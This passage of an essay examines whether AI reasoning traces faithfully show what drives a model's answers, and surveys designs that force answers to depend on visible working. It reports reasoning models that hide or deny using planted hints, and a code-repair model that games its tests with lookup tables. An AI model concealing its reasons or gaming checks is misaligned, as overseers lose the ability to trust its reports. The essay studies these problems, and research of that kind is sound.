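A user who sees one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random disclosure would make the curves for the different hints rise in similar ways, but this doesn't follow when the starting rates are very different. If one trace in a thousand mentions the metadata, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is only 1.6%, so the curve would look almost flat.

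The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held, but the sampling result doesn't have this support.

The reply shows that a trace can omit a hint and still help produce the answer. But such a trace fails as an explanation, because it leaves out the reason the answer changed. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while using one, and compressing a true account can't turn it into a denial. In their revised paper, Barez and colleagues respond to the reply in one sentence, accepting that hint tests may exaggerate the problem but calling any notable degree of unfaithfulness a dangerous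 risk. They don't address the evidence that unmentioned hints can influence the answer through the trace.

An abacus leaves out the same kind of information, such as whether the 38 the operator added to 47 came from an invoice or a guess. But nobody is likely to look for that in the beads, because they show only quantities. A trace is in prose and often contains reasons for the model's choices, so a reader can easily assume those reasons decided the answer.

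### What users can read in late 2026

Anyone who runs a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read its raw trace, but users of the leading commercial models usually can't. OpenAI still withholds raw traces, as it did with o1, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

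It is easy to mistake a summary of a chain of thought for the chain of thought itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. OpenAI had actually released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model.

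A summary like this may be easier to follow than the trace, but it is a weaker record. The model didn't read the summary while working, so the answer can't depend on it. If a summary omits a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the trace also omitted it or the summariser left it out. Outsiders who run the hint test on these models are therefore testing the model and its summariser together.

Users who read only the final answer may see even less. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway. Finding these words in a trace also doesn't show that the model acknowledged relying on the hint. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to substitute the answer for the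 trace.

Anthropic, which develops reasoning models, concluded from its 2025 experiments that advanced ones "very often hide their true thought processes". Pavel Izmailov, of Anthropic and New York University, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", but this is a claim about how the model works, not a test of what its trace leaves out.

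Anthropic has also had trouble keeping its test useful. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4, it wrote that the model used planted hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. In other system cards, it has written that it has no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. That somewhat overstates the change, since newer Claude models, including Fable 5, still follow some planted hints. But when a model ignores a hint, there is no switched answer to score, so as models follow fewer hints, the test provides less evidence about what their traces leave out.

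## Systems built so that the answer must come from the visible working

A hint test can catch an omission only after the model has made it. Some researchers have instead tried to build systems that must take their answers from visible working. The most literal of these does its working on an abacus.

### A network at the abacus

Petruzzellis, Chen and Testolin (2023) trained a neural network to add and subtract on a simulated abacus in *Learning to solve arithmetic problems with a virtual abacus*. The abacus has ten columns, each showing a digit from 0 to 4, so the network works in base 5. The columns stand for ones, fives, twenty-fives and so on, so "12" means one five and two ones, or seven.

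The network sees only two columns at a time and receives the second number digit by digit. It controls a pointer, which selects a column and a bead position, and a signpost, which marks where to resume after a carry. At each step it chooses one of eight actions: moving the pointer in one of four directions, moving the signpost in one of two, sliding the beads in the pointer's column, or submitting, which signals that it has finished with the current digit.

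The network's only memory of its own is its last three views of the frame, which it needs because a single view can be ambiguous. Suppose a column shows 2 and the current digit is 4. The network may still have to add the 4, or it may have just added it to a 3 and still need to carry, since 3 + 4 is 12 in base 5. Three views can't cover a carry that runs through many columns, so the signpost marks the way back. It does part of the job of the note that Turing's forgetful clerk leaves on the tape.

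Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding individual moves as well as results. The network gained 1 point each time it set a column correctly, moved the signpost correctly or submitted a correct partial result. If it made a mistake in any of these, it lost 1 point and the attempt ended. Every action also carried a penalty of 0.05 points, to discourage unnecessary moves. When the researchers removed the reward for setting a column correctly, the network barely learned. Because the rewards depended on the beads showing the right digits, the network could not develop a private code for the digits.

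In one version, the network also gained 0.1 points for moving the pointer closer to the position the standard procedure required, and lost 0.1 points for moving it further away. It did better without this guidance, completing up to 1,145 operations in a row during training, compared with 515 with it.

The training problems had numbers of up to six digits. Petruzzellis and colleagues then extended the frame and tested the best network on numbers of up to 16 digits. Its error rate rose with length but stayed below 1%, even on numbers more than twice as long as any in training. In 100,000 trials with 16-digit numbers it made 601 errors, which they sorted by hand:

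| Kind of error | Share of the 601 |
|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting two digits, outside a carry | 32.9% |
| Moving the signpost right, which a carry requires | 27.7% |
| Carrying | 27.3% |
| Moving the signpost left, to reset it | 12.1% |

The beads show where a mistake happened. In one trial the network had to add these base-5 numbers:

> 2204010440402424 + 3422111404102300
> Network's answer: 11131122400010024
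> Correct answer: 11131122400010224

Only the third digit from the right is wrong. The network had to add 4 and 3 in that column, so it should have left a 2 and carried 1. It left a 0 but must have carried the 1, because the next digits are correct. In another trial, the eight lowest columns were correct and the eight highest still showed the digits of the first number. An onlooker could tell from the final frame that the network had stopped adding halfway, at a column where 3 + 2 required a carry.

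But the beads can't show why the network left a 0 or stopped, because the cause is in the network's layers. It may have computed the wrong digit, or computed the right one and put the pointer in the wrong place. The pattern across many errors is a better clue. From the third column onwards, errors rose and fell in a regular cycle, probably because of the repeating position marks (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) that the researchers had put above the columns to help the network generalise. Stigler's mistakes of five were similar evidence.

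In one respect, this frame gives a fuller record than a human operator's. A person may have heard the answer from a colleague before starting, which the beads would not show. Everything that enters this network during a sum is on the frame or in the stream of digits, so a film of both would capture every outside influence on the answer.

### Taking the question away

A language model can look back at the question while it answers, which lets it bypass its trace. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) prevent this by removing the question before the model answers. Llama 3.1 8B reads a question and writes a trace of 50 to 150 tokens, then the same model predicts the answer from the trace alone. They call this Markovian, a term for processes in which the next state depends only on the present one.

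The reward for a trace is

$$R = \ln \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}')$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $\text{trace}'$ is what the original model wrote for the same question. A trace earns more if it makes the correct answer more probable than the original model's trace did. A separate penalty discourages wording that the original model would find unlikely, which should make a private code harder to learn.

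Training changed what the model wrote. When asked to add fifteen numbers, starting with 1, 47 and 35, the original model gave general advice about adding step by step but never began adding. The trained model wrote the running totals 48, 83, 141 and so on, up to the correct total, 761.

To measure the cost in accuracy, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but left the question visible:

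| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| School science | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Simple word problems | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Longer word problems | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average but by 13 on the exam questions, perhaps because a short trace has to preserve enough of the question and its answer choices. On the longer word problems, a variant of the training method reached 62.2% with the question hidden, so the restriction itself may reduce accuracy very little on those problems.

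The answer now has to come from the trace, but it may come only from the last line. The trace for the fifteen-number sum includes "The answer is 761", which is enough for the second run to produce the answer. Viteri and colleagues do not claim full faithfulness, because the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write steps to match. They consider this unlikely in practice, and they are probably right for a sum of fifteen numbers, since the original model almost never solved one.

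They also damaged the traces, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On the science questions, accuracy fell 25 percentage points more for the model with the hidden question than for the other model. Some of that difference follows from the design, since a model that can't see the question has only the trace to work from. On the fifteen-number sums, the damage affected both models about equally. Replacing 20% of the characters made them lose roughly half of their correct answers, even when the question was visible. Hiding the question adds little to reliance on the trace when the model already needs its written totals.

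This design doesn't guarantee shared meaning either. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* explains that a monitor is useful only if the trace shares information with the output and the monitor can extract that information. Viteri and colleagues have some evidence that other models can extract it. Llama's traces on the word problems also made the correct answers more probable for three other models, including GPT-2, which is much smaller and probably couldn't decipher a sophisticated private code.

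### Changing what the model learns from

Jia and colleagues keep the question visible to the model and intervene only when reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights. They tried four methods. The update mask recomputes the answer while blocking attention from the answer to the question. The gradient mask leaves that attention in place but stops training from strengthening it. The CoT gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the change in weights. FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the question, so that relying on it directly earns less reward.

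Even with attention to the question blocked, the trace's stored keys and values can carry an unwritten result to the answer. Viteri and colleagues' second run avoids this problem because it starts from only the words of the trace.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion weights solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a Stanford professor, and the guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom wrote the guessed number in its trace. All four methods made the number appear much more often, and the CoT gradient also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong. However, Jia and colleagues counted any trace that contained the guessed number as a mention. A model that does the arithmetic correctly will write that number whenever the guess is right, so this count can't show whether the model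 was disclosing the guess or just working out the answer.

A further test gives better evidence. It compared how much the answer changed when the guess was altered in the question and when it was altered in the trace. With ordinary training, the question came to matter more and more. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, the trace mattered about as much as the question, or more.

In the second experiment, a model had to repair a faulty program and earned a reward if the repaired program passed a set of tests the model could see. It could cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. Under every method, the repaired programs eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a hidden set. After ordinary training, the traces described routine debugging and almost never contained the table. The update mask, the CoT gradient and FACT made the table appear in the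 trace much more often, so a reader could see the cheating more often. The gradient mask did not have this effect.

Jia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints in testing. Models trained with the CoT gradient and with ordinary training were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about as often. When the CoT-gradient model followed a wrong hint, about 90% of its traces reflected the hint at least implicitly. This share fell after ordinary training. They didn't try the two masks at this size because the extra computation grows with the square of the text's length.

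These methods change how the model is trained but not how it runs afterward. They make the trace more likely to carry the information that determines the answer, but they don't guarantee it, because the model can still read the question while it answers.

### Letting another program do the work

A stricter design takes the calculation away from the language model. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced PAL (program-aided language models), in which the model writes its steps as Python code and an interpreter runs them. They give the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold ones. A model that reasoned in prose subtracted the 6 and got 62. A correct program computes 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

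PAL solved 72.0% of a set of school mathematics problems using OpenAI's Codex, while the same model writing its steps in prose solved 65.6%. When Gao and colleagues replaced a number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits, PAL's score fell to 61.2% and the prose score to 23.1%. But the interpreter only prevents mistakes in executing the program. If the model writes a program that wrongly subtracts the returned loaves, the interpreter will run it correctly and return the wrong answer, 62.

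*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses this division of labour to make the working faithful. A language model first translates the question into a program with comments in plain English. An interpreter or similar tool then runs the program, and the output is the answer. When the model had to predict the output without the tool, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 50.8 percentage points, so the model couldn't reliably do the tool's work itself.

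Compared with reasoning in prose, the method raised Codex's accuracy on school mathematics from 63.3% to 72.3%, but lowered it from 72.5% to 63.0% on questions that need several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In the pear example, the model supplies the densities from its own knowledge and the tool only compares them. The tool can therefore execute the working exactly even when the facts in it are false. In one case, the working placed Afghanistan and India inside Pakistan but still led to a correct answer about Alexander the Great.

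The interpreter also ignores the comments, and it would run the bakery program just as well if a variable called `loaves_sold` held the number of loaves returned. A programmer can tell from the code what the machine will do, but the comments and variable names may be wrong. A larger gap, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the translation stage is "still opaque", because nothing in the program shows why the model wrote it.

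Later systems replaced Python with formal logic. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a problem into logic, and a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying given conditions, draws the conclusions. The reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful only if the translation is correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can badly distort the result. It also describes LINC, a system that makes several translations and takes a majority vote. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), the solver can relax the logic when a translation is faulty or has no single answer.

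Reasoning models complicate this design because they write a long trace before the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 traces and programs from three such models on scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. They had told the models to leave the solving to the program, but the models worked on the solution in 85% of the traces.

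Most programs then recomputed the answer from scratch. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the trace. A few dozen just printed it. For example, a model might work out 204 + 443 in its trace and then write the program `print(647)`. The output of such a program depends entirely on visible code, and the interpreter runs it perfectly, but the calculation happened outside the program.

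Checking the output doesn't expose programs that just print the trace's answer. All 26 that did so passed when that answer was correct. When it was wrong, all 19 that printed it failed, while 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search were correct. Another 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the trace, despite searching independently.

Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving in traces by about a quarter, but a structural change worked far better. In two scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues replaced names and times with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This cut the text the models used for solving by 97% without lowering accuracy. Viteri and colleagues hide the question from the run that gives the answer, whereas Amonkar and colleagues hide the values from the model that writes the program. A model that isn't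 given the times can't print a meeting time it has worked out in advance, but the method doesn't show why it wrote one program rather than another.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Unlike an interpreter, which runs bad reasoning as readily as good, a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Lean, the checker behind many recent results in AI mathematics, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

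On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Readers can all overlook a wrong sign in a prose proof, but if it makes a step invalid, the kernel that checks the proof code will reject that step. This check doesn't require anyone to trust the model or know that a model wrote the proof.

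The kernel checks the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript says. Lean's definitions can surprise a newcomer. For natural numbers, it defines 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A theorem that uses this kind of subtraction may be true in Lean but mean something different from what a reader expects. The translation problem therefore remains, but only in the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and readers can ignore the thousands of lines that prove it.

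A valid proof also need not show how anyone found it. Take the formula for adding the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A standard proof checks the formula for *n* = 1 and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next:

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

Every step of the proof is valid, but none of them shows where the formula came from. The proof would be the same whether the writer got the formula by pairing the first number with the last, by spotting a pattern in 1, 3, 6, 10, or from a book.

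The same gap exists in research mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The Lean code helps researchers check the exponent, but it doesn't record what led the model to 9/4 or which ideas it tried and dropped. A collection of proofs also doesn't show how often the model failed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems before OpenAI posted the October manuscripts, which report solutions or progress on 372.

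This may not matter for a theorem, because a valid proof is reason enough to believe it, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the model works or whether it will reason well on a problem that has no checker. They would need the trace, which has the same uncertainties as any other trace.

### Which properties each design secures

In this table, "yes" means the design guarantees the property. "No" means the design doesn't guarantee it, though a particular trace or program may still have the property.

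| Design | Step validity | Causal dependence | Sufficiency | Shared meaning | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual abacus | No, but an onlooker can check each move | Yes, the beads hold the only running total | Yes, with the pointer, signpost, remaining digits and last three views | Yes, the rewards enforced it | Yes for outside influences, no for the network's choice of moves |
| Answer predicted from the trace alone | No | Yes, but perhaps only on the last line | Yes, even without the question | No, though other models could use the traces | No |
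| Information-flow training | No | No, but training makes it stronger | Yes, because the question stays in the text | No | No, but shortcuts appear in the trace more often |
| Program that an interpreter runs | Yes for the run, no for the translation | Yes | Yes, with the interpreter and any input values | Yes for the code, no for names and comments | Yes for the run, no for the choice of program |
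| Proof checked in Lean | Yes | Yes for Lean's verdict, no for the discovery | Yes, with Lean and its libraries | Yes for the formal rules, but readers must check the definitions | No, the search is missing |
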